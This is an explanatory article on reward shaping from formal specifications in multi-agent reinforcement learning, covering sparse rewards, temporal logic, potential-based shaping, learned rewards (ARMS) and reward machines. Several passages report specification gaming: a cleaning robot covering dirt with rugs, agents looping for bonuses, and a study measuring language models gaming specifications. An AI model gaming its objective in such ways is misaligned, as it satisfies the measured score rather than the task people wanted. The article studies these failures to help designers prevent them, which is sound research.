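# Reward shaping from formal specifications in multi-agent reinforcement learning

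## Teams of learning agents, their rewards, and formal specifications

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each affecting what the others experience. The agents may be warehouse robots, drones, cars or players in a video game. A designer doesn't program their behaviour directly, but writes a reward, a number that each agent receives after every step. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agents' behaviour to maximize the total reward. The designer has to express everything the team should do through this reward, and designers often get it wrong. Reward shaping is the practice of adding to the reward, or replacing it, to give the agents more frequent guidance. One way to shape a reward is to first write the task in a formal language, a notation with exact semantics, and have a program compute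 the reward from that specification.

### From one agent to a team

With a single agent, a state is a full description of the environment at one moment, such as a robot's position and whether a door is open. An action is a move available to the agent, and the agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. An episode is one run from start to finish.

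The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.60 to the return at γ = 0.95, compared with about 0.001 at γ = 0.5. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also interprets γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. In its example, a Mars rover's battery fails with probability 0.05 after every move, so γ = 0.95.

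A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends a Markov decision process to several agents. The agents all choose at once, and their choices form a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N). The environment then moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and joint action. Each agent i receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′). *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a cooperative version in which the joint state is the list of the agents' local states and the whole team shares one reward function. When rewards differ between agents, there may be no policy that is best for everyone, so researchers look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. In practice, agents rarely see the full state, so many systems use centralized training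 with decentralized execution, in which agents share information while learning and then act on their own observations.

Teams are harder to train than single agents, partly because the numbers of joint actions and positions grow exponentially with team size. In a foraging game that Albrecht and colleagues use, robots on a grid collect items. Each robot has six actions, so three robots have 6³ = 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. Similarly, two agents on 25 cells can stand in 625 arrangements, and three can stand in 15,625. A designer could treat the team as one large agent choosing joint actions, but Neary and colleagues consider that this quickly becomes intractable. Albrecht and colleagues compared this central approach with independent learning on an 11-by-11 grid with two robots and two items, one of which takes both robots to lift. The central learner had to explore 36 joint actions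 in each state, while the two independent learners explored six each. Over 50 training runs, the independent learners learned faster, although both approaches eventually reached the optimal 13-step solution.

Independent learning has a price of its own, which is non-stationarity: each agent's environment changes as the others learn. From where agent i stands, the other agents are part of the environment, and the probability of the next state is

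Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others, the sum runs over every combination of those actions, and the product runs over the other agents' policies πⱼ. Nothing physical changes during training, but the πⱼ do, and so Tᵢ does too.

The Stag Hunt, a small game that Albrecht and colleagues also discuss, shows what this does to learning. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0. Hunting hare pays 3 if the partner went for the stag and 2 if both chose hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, then stag is worth 4p on average and hare is worth 2 + p, so stag is the better choice only when p is above 2/3. Early in training the partner acts more or less at random, p is about 1/2, and hare wins by 2.5 to 2. Each agent drifts toward hare, which lowers p for the other, and the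 pair can settle on 2 each when 4 each was available. (Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so neither agent can escape alone.)

The remaining difficulty is credit assignment. With a single agent, this means working out which earlier action led to a later reward. When several agents share a reward, it also means working out whose action led to it. Suppose three foraging robots try to collect an item, two of them lift it, and all three receive +1. The third robot was too weak to contribute, but its learning algorithm still reinforces its action because a reward followed.

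### Rewards that come too rarely

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. A four-digit combination lock is an everyday example. It opens only when all four digits are right, so pulling on it with three correct digits gives the same result as pulling on it with none.

Suppose two agents move on a grid of 25 cells, one of which holds a switch, and the team is rewarded only when both stand on the switch at the same time. If the untrained agents' positions are random and independent, each agent is on the switch with probability 1/25 at any step, and both are there with probability 1/25 × 1/25 = 1/625. Requiring three agents on the switch lowers this to 1/15,625, and each further agent divides the chance by 25. Over an episode of 40 steps, with positions redrawn at every step, a lone agent would find the reward about 80% of the time, a pair about 6% and a trio about a quarter of 1%. Real agents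 walk from cell to cell, so their successes tend to bunch together and even more episodes pass with none. Until the first success, the rewards give the learning algorithm no way to rank policies, because every policy it has tried scored zero.

Researchers deliberately build this structure into their benchmarks. In one from Neary and colleagues, a red button works only while two agents stand on it together. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a task in which enough rovers must observe a point of interest at the same time, and the team receives its reward only when the episode ends. In *MIR*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a general pattern in which the joint action sequences that lead to a reward become exponentially rarer as the space to explore grows. Tasks with several stages are even harder. In the robot soccer example of *Generative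 World Models of Tasks* (2025), one agent must win the ball and pass to a second, which must receive it, turn and shoot, all before the first reward for a goal.

Designers accept sparse rewards because they are easy to specify correctly. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) uses a reward of +1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere, which requires no domain knowledge beyond the task itself. A denser reward requires the designer to judge which intermediate steps are good, and with several learners an error in that judgment can spread. Abboud and Gal (2026) note in *ARMS* that sparse rewards hurt teams more than single agents because the agents are all adapting to one another. They add that shaping is also riskier for teams because it can change which sets of policies are Nash equilibria.

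### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

A reward is misleading if some behaviour other than the intended task maximizes it. For example, a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish rewards them for hanging up on difficult callers, because that is the quickest way to finish those calls.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designer wanted. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for minimizing visible clutter and pushes things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. They collect 26 anecdotes and separate cases where the learner literally satisfies a badly written reward from cases where it breaks a constraint of the environment that its developers thought would hold. Current language models also game specifications, and *Towards Understanding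 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures this across eight settings, five of which are unrelated to coding.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, demonstrated specification gaming in a very small environment. A single cleaning robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The reward is the number of cells that a sensor does not read as dirty, which includes any cell under a rug. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, and they earned almost the same reward. One always used the rug, scoring 24 out of 24 and delivering no dirt to the bin. The other vacuumed up the dirt and carried it to the bin, scoring 23.9 and delivering 3.6 units on average. Osei then trained a robot on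 the sensor's count for 500 episodes. It finished with a score of 23, having laid two rugs and delivered nothing.

The same experiment shows how rarity and misdirection make each other worse. A robot acting at random will soon cover some dirt, because that takes one action. Delivering dirt requires finding it, picking it up, finding the bin and putting it down, so trial and error reaches the exploit long before the task. Osei then penalized rugs and undelivered dirt, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning to the training data. The new robot laid no rugs and delivered two of the four units, again with a sensor score of 23. This was a real improvement on one fixed layout, but it depended on Osei knowing the exploits and penalizing each one.

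### Writing the task as a formula

A formal specification is a statement of the task in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can check whether a run satisfies it. The program does not look at the raw environment. It looks at a list of yes-or-no facts, and a labelling function, which may be a piece of code or a physical sensor, determines which facts hold in each state. A run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … thus produces a trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, where L is the labelling function and each entry is the set of facts true at that step. (Neary and colleagues use a variant that outputs events, such as "red button pressed", and that also takes the current stage of the task as an input.)

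Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about a single trace. It has the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), plus operators for time. Because training runs end, we need the definitions for finite traces, which *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) gives as follows.

| Formula | Reading | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| ◯φ | next φ | the trace has a step t + 1 and φ is true there |
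| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at t or some later step, and φ is true at every step from t up to that one |
| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ is true at t or some later step |
| □φ | always φ | φ is true at t and at every later step |

Only "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ".

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the language with a wildfire on a 3-by-3 grid. Cells c, f and i are burning, and a firefighter and a medic set out from the same corner. Write c₁ for "the firefighter is in cell c" and c₂ for "the medic is in cell c", and likewise for the other cells. Three requirements on the team then translate like this:

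- "The firefighter puts out every fire" becomes ◇c₁ ∧ ◇f₁ ∧ ◇i₁, taking arrival in a burning cell to mean that the fire there goes out.
- "The two never lose radio contact", which works over at most two cells, becomes □(distance < 3).
- "The medic stays out of a burning cell until the firefighter has dealt with it" becomes (¬c₂ U c₁) ∧ (¬f₂ U f₁) ∧ (¬i₂ U i₁).

Hsu and colleagues give each agent its own trace, but one joint trace of both agents is enough to interpret these three formulas.

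Translating a task into LTL requires decisions that English leaves open. "Until" in LTL requires its second half to happen at some point, so the third formula already requires the firefighter to reach all three fires and makes the first redundant. The placement of brackets also matters. In the example with two agents and a switch, let on₁ and on₂ mean that agent 1 and agent 2, respectively, are standing on the switch. The formula ◇on₁ ∧ ◇on₂ is true even if one agent visits at step 3 and the other at step 30, so a team trained on it could satisfy it without ever opening the door. The intended task is ◇(on₁ ∧ on₂), which requires both agents to be on the switch at the same time.

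The radio requirement is a safety property, meaning that something must "never" happen, and one bad step violates it permanently. The firefighting requirement is a goal, meaning that something must "eventually" happen. One good step satisfies each part of it, and before that, failure is certain only when time runs out. Agents can satisfy most safety properties by standing still for the whole episode, and a team that only has to reach a goal may crash on the way. Useful specifications therefore usually combine the two, as the "until" formula does in a single operator.

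Without a formula, a designer has to balance such requirements with hand-picked numbers. Hsu and colleagues imagine rewards of +50 for each fire put out, +10 for each victim rescued, and −100 whenever the pair lose contact or the medic enters a fire. They say the firefighter then takes its own quickest route, while the medic, who must stay in range, moves back and forth between two cells as a victim waits.

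The alternative is to state the task exactly and then compute the reward from the statement. The crudest way, giving a reward of 1 if the finished trace satisfies the formula and 0 if not, leaves the two agents at the switch with the same 1/625 as before. Practical methods therefore use the specification to produce more than a pass or fail. Some translate it into a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task and gives reward on its transitions. Others compute the trace's robustness, which measures how far it is from satisfying or violating the formula. Either may give the agents something to learn from before their first complete success. Whether it also stops them from gaming the reward depends on the formula and on the facts used to evaluate it. "Eventually every cell is clean" states exactly what Osei wanted, but a labelling function that took its facts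 from Osei's sensor would still count a rug as a clean floor.

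## Shaping without a specification: potentials and learned rewards in path finding

Designers were adding hand-made bonuses to sparse rewards long before anyone computed bonuses from a formal specification. Such a bonus can teach the wrong behavior even when it rewards progress toward the goal. The standard fix is potential-based shaping, which some specification-based methods also use, for instance by treating progress through an automaton as the potential.

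### A bonus worth more than the task

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching an exit and nothing otherwise. To help it along, the designer pays 1 point whenever it steps onto a certain cell on the way. The agent can step onto that cell at once, and it reaches the exit ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, taking the bonus once and then finishing is worth

1 + 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 4.49.

The agent can also step off the cell and back on again, collecting a point every second step and never finishing. That is worth

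1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

An agent that maximizes its return will therefore step on and off forever. Raising the exit prize to 13 would make finishing the better choice here, but if the exit were 20 steps away, the prize would have to be above 35. The designer would have to redo this calculation for every bonus and every distance. In a team, a looping agent also hinders its partner, because it isn't standing on the switch where the partner needs it.

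In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) treats this as the standard example of shaping failing and the one that prompted the theory below.

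### Paying for the change in a potential

Looping pays because the agent earns something for arriving and loses nothing for leaving. Potential-based shaping adds the missing charge. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might say how promising the state looks. The agent then receives the discounted change in potential at every step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, let Φ be 1 on the bonus cell and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the cell earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping off earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns zero. Passing over the cell on the way to the exit also adds zero, so finishing is worth 3.49 and looping is worth 0, as in the task without the bonus.

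The same cancellation happens on any run s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Each potential in the middle of the run is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same discount both times, which leaves only the two ends:

Σ γᵏ [γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best.

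Bahrpeyma points out that individual steps around a loop can earn large shaping rewards, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop never earns any. A loop of n steps that starts and ends in state s earns a total of −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero or γ is 1. The sum does establish that no policy gains on another by looping.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. If there are two exits and the designer leaves a potential of 5 on one of them, a run that ends there after T steps earns an extra 5γᵀ, and the agent may choose that exit just for the extra reward. A potential learned during training will generally break the condition unless the programmer enforces it.

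Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of a single agent. They also proved that any other bonus on transitions between states may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bonuses without this form caused several well-known bugs in earlier shaping schemes. The theorem does not guarantee that shaping will help the agent learn. For example, giving every state the same potential satisfies the theorem but gives the agent no guidance.

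### The same equilibria, but not the same outcome

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the theorem to multiple agents. When the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping shifts the return of every policy agent i could choose by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so i's best responses stay the same. This is true for every agent, so the set of Nash equilibria doesn't change, however many agents receive shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse as well, that a bonus without the potential form may create a false equilibrium in some game.

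Neither result shows which equilibrium a team will reach, or how quickly. A bad potential only slows learning for a single agent whose algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy eventually, but it can lead a team to settle permanently on a worse equilibrium.

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with an estimated return for every state and action and adjusts one entry after each step. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping a Q-learning agent with Φ has the same effect on its behaviour as leaving it unshaped and initialising its table entries for each state s to Φ(s), provided the agent chooses actions by comparing the estimates within a state. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this still holds with several agents. A potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is, and it affects what the agent tries first. In a team, this also changes what the other agents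 experience.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game for two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and they get 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, as is coordinating on a or on b. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could have taken the safe branch instead. They trained four groups of Q-learning agents and repeated each experiment 100 times.

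| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Coordinated for 10 about 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | Coordinated for 10 every time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Never coordinated; settled on the safe 9 |
| Plain bonus that favours mismatching | Mismatched and lost 10 |

The plain bonus gave 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching. After subtracting the loss of 10 for a mismatch, a mismatch was worth 30 in total and a match only 20, so the bonus had changed the game. The equally misguided potential could not change the game, but it steered the agents away from the best outcome. It also made them settle after 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for the unshaped agents. Faster convergence after shaping therefore does not necessarily mean that a team has benefited. The agents lost only one point in this game, but the theorem puts no limit on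 such losses. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the worse equilibrium gives half the reward of the better one.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer often doesn't know a good potential in advance and would rather compute one from what the agents have learned so far. This is dynamic reward shaping. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that both guarantees survive if the reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent was there:

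F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where the agent was in s at time t and reached s′ at time t′. The amount added on arrival is still the amount subtracted on departure, so the sum collapses as before.

Researchers had thought that an agent could not converge until its potential stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never stop changing. In a maze with a shortest route of 41 steps, they drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a cell. The agent still learned the shortest route, though more slowly than without shaping. They then gave random potentials to two agents in a version of the coordination game with a safe branch worth 5. Unshaped agents learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time, and randomly shaped agents learned it more often. None of the groups converged on mismatched actions. The random potentials carried no information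 about the game, but they changed how the agents explored.

Recent systems rely on this result. *MARS-RA* (2026) scores how much agents contribute to a joint task and turns the scores, which change during training, into a dynamic potential. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise proves that its shaping does not change the equilibria before using it.

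An implementation can easily lose this guarantee. Many systems store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose a cell's potential rises from 1 to 3 during training, and the program updates the stored rewards for entering the cell but not those for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, entering now adds 2.7 and leaving subtracts 0.9 after discounting, so the agent gains 1.8 from each loop. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing both terms with the current potential avoids this, but the agent is then solving a slightly different shaped problem after every update. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential measurably affected how well shaping worked with deep neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

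Potentials can also depend on actions, as in the advice "move toward the landmark your teammate isn't heading for". Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021) used such potentials in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The subtracted term Φ(s, a) differs between actions in the same state, so it can change which action looks best. Xiao and colleagues correct for this by adding the potential back when they update the policy. On three tasks with sparse rewards, their agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained on the sparse reward alone. Their convergence proof assumes that every agent knows the others' actions and that value estimates are linear in fixed features, but deep networks' estimates aren't linear in this way.

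### Written requirements for a factory

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, came closer to working from a specification, although they wrote theirs in English and translated it by hand. They simulated a factory with a 5-by-5 grid of machines and up to eight agents. Each agent carries an item to machines that perform four tasks on it, then takes it to the exit. The main requirement is to complete the items as fast as possible. The agents should also use only the machines they need, stay on the marked paths and avoid collisions. They must freeze whenever an emergency signal is on. This conflicts with speed, because an agent that ignores the signal finishes sooner.

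Ritz and colleagues turned these requirements into a potential, which is a running score. It rises by 1 for each finished task and falls by 0.1 for each step, 0.2 for each machine use, 0.1 for each attempt to leave the path, 0.4 for each collision and 1 for each emergency violation. The reward at each step is the change in this score.

They computed the change with γ = 1, while the learning algorithms used γ = 0.95 in most experiments. The theorem requires the two to be equal, as they acknowledge. For example, suppose the potential is 1 on one cell and 0 elsewhere. An agent gains 1 by entering the cell and loses 1 × 0.95 by leaving a step later, so each loop yields a net reward of 0.05. Repeating the loop forever yields about 0.51 in total. Entering the cell and staying there yields 1, because the agent never incurs the penalty for leaving. If the discounts matched, the agent would lose 0.05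 for each step it stayed, and both strategies would yield a total of zero.

This loop isn't possible in the factory, because the counts in the score never go down. But the potential is also used differently there than in the theorem. Ritz and colleagues dropped the original reward and trained only on changes in the potential. A change in a running count amounts to a reward for each event, so their agents were learning from an ordinary reward with hand-picked weights, and there was no separate objective for the theorem to preserve. If all the theorem's conditions had held, including a zero potential at the end, every policy would have received the same total reward.

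In one experiment they did match the discounts and add a final state with zero potential, and they took the results as evidence that the mismatch makes little practical difference. That inference looks weak, because the telescoping sum gives every policy the same expected return in that experiment. The agents' behaviour must therefore have come from some feature of the training that the sum does not include.

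The experiments reveal more about which requirements agents can learn together. A reward of 5 points for a completed item and nothing for single tasks was too sparse for the agents to learn. Rewarding single tasks worked, but the agents kept breaking the other rules. With four agents, adding the penalties reduced violations without making the runs longer. With eight agents, which had to compete for machines and passages, the penalties still reduced violations, but the team took more steps to finish.

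The timing of the penalties also mattered. When Ritz and colleagues held back some of them until episodes 2,000 and 3,000 of 5,000, eight agents learning independently broke almost as few rules as under the full penalties and finished about as fast as agents without penalties. The benefit was smaller for two algorithms that train on a single team reward. It was clearest with emergency signals and six agents. With full penalties from the start, the agents learned to obey the signal but couldn't finish within the 50 steps allowed. When the penalties began around episode 2,500, the agents finished and kept violations low. The final reward function was the same in both cases, so even a faithful translation of the requirements can fail if agents face all of it before they learn the basic task.

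### Learning the reward from rankings

*ARMS*, which Abboud and Gal published in May 2026, replaces the hand-made potential with a dense reward learned from the sparse one. It trains the agents on the learned reward alone. The idea comes from SORS, a single-agent method that Farzan Memarian and colleagues published in 2021.

The task is path finding on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles on 30% of the map. Each agent has a goal cell and gets a new one whenever it arrives. It observes the 11-by-11 area around it, including other agents and the next cells of a planned route to its goal. The environment gives a reward of 0.01 for each step onto a cell of the route. To make this reward sparse, Abboud and Gal withhold it and deliver the accumulated total every 10, 20 or 30 steps.

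Training alternates between two phases. In one, the agents act and learn from the current version of the learned reward. In the other, the program draws pairs of 16-step segments from their recent experience and compares them by the environment's reward. It then adjusts a neural network, which assigns a reward to each action given what the agent sees, so that its totals rank the segments in the same order. If F(A) and F(B) are the discounted totals of the learned reward over segments A and B, the model's probability that B is the better one is

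P(B better than A) = exp F(B) / (exp F(A) + exp F(B)),

and the loss is −log of the probability given to the correct answer, summed over all pairs. (The formula in the paper has the two segments the wrong way round, evidently a slip.) If B really is better and the network gives it 0.5 against 0.2 for A, the probability is 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. Widening the gap to 2 raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13.

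These comparisons are noisy. When rewards arrive every 20 steps, about one in five 16-step segments contain no reward, and when they arrive every 30 steps, nearly half do. A reward that arrives near the start of a segment is mostly for steps taken before the segment began. Even so, the method learns something useful at a delay of 30 steps.

The theoretical argument for ARMS relies on total-order equivalence. Two reward functions are total-order equivalent if they rank every pair of trajectories the same way. Abboud and Gal hold the other agents' policies fixed, so that agent i faces a single-agent problem. They then apply a theorem from SORS that order-equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in a deterministic environment. If this holds for every agent and every choice of the others' policies, then the best responses are unchanged, and so are the Nash equilibria.

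Both conditions are demanding. The environment has to be deterministic because keeping the order of returns doesn't keep the order of their averages. If three runs have returns of 0, 1 and 3, an even gamble between the worst and the best has an expected return of 1.5, which is better than getting the middle run for certain. A new reward that gives the runs 0, 2 and 3 keeps their order but makes the middle run better than the gamble. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it shifts all returns from a given starting state by the same amount. The grid is deterministic, but the trained agents choose their actions partly at random, so each of them still faces chance. The second condition requires the order to match exactly on every pair of trajectories, which a network trained on sampled segments can only approximate. The theorem is therefore better read as motivation for the design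 than as a guarantee about the trained system.

Abboud and Gal compared ARMS with the delayed reward alone and with a potential based on the distance to the goal. The table shows the total route reward agents had collected by the end of training, averaged over ten runs. These agents used independent PPO, a common algorithm in which each agent learns from its own estimates.

| Agents | Delay in steps | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
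|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

With a multi-agent version of PPO that uses centralized training, ARMS had the greatest advantage for 16 and 32 agents. It gave no advantage when the environment gave its reward at every step, as expected, since ARMS only reconstructs missing feedback. The distance potential was also a fairly weak baseline. It counted horizontal and vertical steps but ignored obstacles, so it often rewarded agents for walking into dead ends. A potential based on the remaining length of the planned route would have been a harder test.

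### Stepping back and forth

Despite those totals, Abboud and Gal found that the agents almost never reached their goals. Teams of 8 and 16 agents trained with ARMS and independent PPO reached about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps, counting all the agents together. The agents had learned to step off the route and back onto it, collecting the 0.01 on every second step.

This resembles the bonus loop at the start of the section, except that looping was the best policy under that reward. Here, an agent that walks steadily along its route can earn twice as much as one that steps back and forth, so stepping back and forth is a suboptimal policy that training can get stuck in. A theorem about equilibria doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't establish whether training will find a good equilibrium.

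Abboud and Gal attribute the trap to a feedback loop between the two phases. Early in training, agents block one another and produce many similar segments. The reward network learns from these segments, so it gets little information about how to value anything else. The agents then adapt to the learned reward and produce more segments like them.

Raising the weight that PPO gives to randomness from 0.023 to 0.35 helped by making the agents explore more. With independent PPO, the teams of 8 and 16 then reached about eight or nine goals per episode, and the team of 32 went from about 3 to 30. Results varied widely between runs, and with centralized training the team of 8 barely improved. Even 30 goals is less than one per agent in 256 steps, on a map only 20 cells wide. The total reward at the end of training tended to fall as exploration rose, so anyone choosing between the settings by reward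 alone could have picked the agents that rarely reached a goal. But the formula "eventually agent i is at its goal" would have been false for nearly all of those agents.

The agents trained with more exploration also did well on 50 maps they had never seen. Teams of 32 had about 45% fewer collisions with ARMS than without shaping, and teams of 8 about 21% fewer. Abboud and Gal also conclude that ARMS agents complete their tasks more often than the baselines, but they report goal counts only for agents trained with ARMS, so it is unclear whether the unshaped agents, which earned much less reward, reached fewer goals.

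## Reward machines that divide a team's task

With ARMS, the reward depended only on the latest step, so agents could earn it by stepping off a route and back on. A reward machine also records what has already happened, because its states represent the stages of the task. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines for single agents in 2018. In 2021, Neary and colleagues applied them to teams by splitting the team's machine into a smaller one for each agent, so that the agents could train separately.

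### Three agents and three buttons

A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u_I, Σ, δ, σ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of states,
- u_I is the state in which the machine starts,
- Σ is a finite set of events,
- δ(u, e) is the next state if event e happens in state u, and
- σ(u, u′) is the reward for moving from u to u′.

If δ has no entry for an event in the current state, the machine stays in that state and the reward is 0. Neary and colleagues use only machines that reward completing the task. The reward is 1 on entering a final state and 0 otherwise. No transition leads out of a final state, so agents can't collect the reward twice.

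Their main example has three agents on a grid. Agent 1 has to reach a goal, but a red region blocks its path. A yellow region blocks agent 2, and a green one blocks agent 3. Pressing the button of the same colour opens each region. One agent is enough to press yellow or green, but the red button works only while two agents stand on it. The machine has eight states, and a successful run looks like this:

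| Event | Transition | Consequence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 presses yellow | u_I → u₁ | Agent 2 can cross the yellow region | 0 |
| Agent 2 presses green | u₁ → u₂ | Agent 3 can cross the green region | 0 |
| Agent 2 steps onto red | u₂ → u₃ | One agent is in place | 0 |
| Agent 3 steps onto red | u₃ → u₅ | Both agents are in place | 0 |
| The red button activates | u₅ → u₆ | Agent 1 can cross the red region | 0 |
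| Agent 1 reaches the goal | u₆ → u₇ | The task is complete | 1 |

If agent 3 gets to the red button before agent 2, the machine passes through u₄ instead of u₃. If an agent steps off too early, the machine goes back a state. (The sample run printed in the paper leaves out agent 2's step onto red, and without it the machine would never get past u₄.)

### A table of estimates for each stage

Agent 1 should walk toward the yellow button at the start and away from it later, so its position determines the right move only when combined with the reward machine's state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which is mainly about unreliable event detection, gives this as the reason standard algorithms such as Q-learning work with reward machines.

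Q-learning with reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues also introduced, keeps a separate table q_u of estimated returns for each machine state u. Suppose an agent takes action a in position s, arrives in s′ with reward r, and the machine moves from u to u′. The update is

q_u(s, a) ← (1 − α) q_u(s, a) + α [r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next action a′. When the stage changes, the maximum comes from the next stage's table, so the value of finishing gradually spreads back to earlier stages.

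The algorithm then reuses the same step for every other machine state. It looks up the transition and reward that would have followed if the machine had been in that state, and updates that state's table too. This is useful in Neary and colleagues' rendezvous task, where all agents must stand on a meeting cell at the same time and then go to separate goals. If an agent reaches its goal before the meeting, it earns nothing, but it would have earned 1 after the meeting. With Neary and colleagues' α of 0.8, the entry for that move in the post-meeting table rises from 0 to 0.8, so the agent starts learning the way to its goal before it has ever completed a meeting.

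These extra updates assume that a move would have the same result at every stage of the task. In the buttons task, a region that stops an agent at first lets it through after the button press, so a failed move before the press is no evidence about the same move afterwards. Neary and colleagues' definition of movement doesn't account for this change because it includes only the agent's position and action. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) corrected the definition by letting movement depend on the machine's state as well.

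### Splitting the machine

A designer could apply this algorithm to the whole team as one large agent. Neary and colleagues calculate that, for three agents on a 10-by-10 grid, the table would need about two billion values. They instead use projection, which gives each agent a small machine containing only the events relevant to that agent.

The designer first chooses these events. For agent 1 they are the yellow press, the activation of the red button and the arrival at the goal. The program then merges any two states that an event outside this set connects, because agent 1 cannot tell them apart. The green press connects u₁ to u₂, and the steps onto the red button connect u₂, u₃, u₄ and u₅. This leaves four states:

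{u_I} → {u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅} → {u₆} → {u₇}

The three arrows are the yellow press, the red activation and the arrival. Agent 1's task is thus to press yellow, wait for red and go to the goal, and its table needs at most 100 × 5 × 3 = 1,500 values for 100 cells, five actions and three unfinished stages. (In some machines, the same event leads from two merged states to two different ones. The program then merges those as well, so that every event has only one outcome.)

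Agents 2 and 3 don't observe the arrival at the goal, so u₆ and u₇ merge in their machines. A merged state is final if it contains a final state of the team's machine. Both agents therefore receive their reward of 1 when the red button activates, before the team has finished.

A poor choice of events can change the task. If agent 1 could not observe the yellow press, its machine would start at the stage of waiting for red, and the agent would have no incentive to press yellow. Neary and colleagues therefore give a condition that a program can check. The check runs the small machines side by side as one large machine, called their parallel composition. An event that several agents share must move all of their machines or none. Any other event moves only the machine that contains it. The composition is in a final state when all the small machines are.

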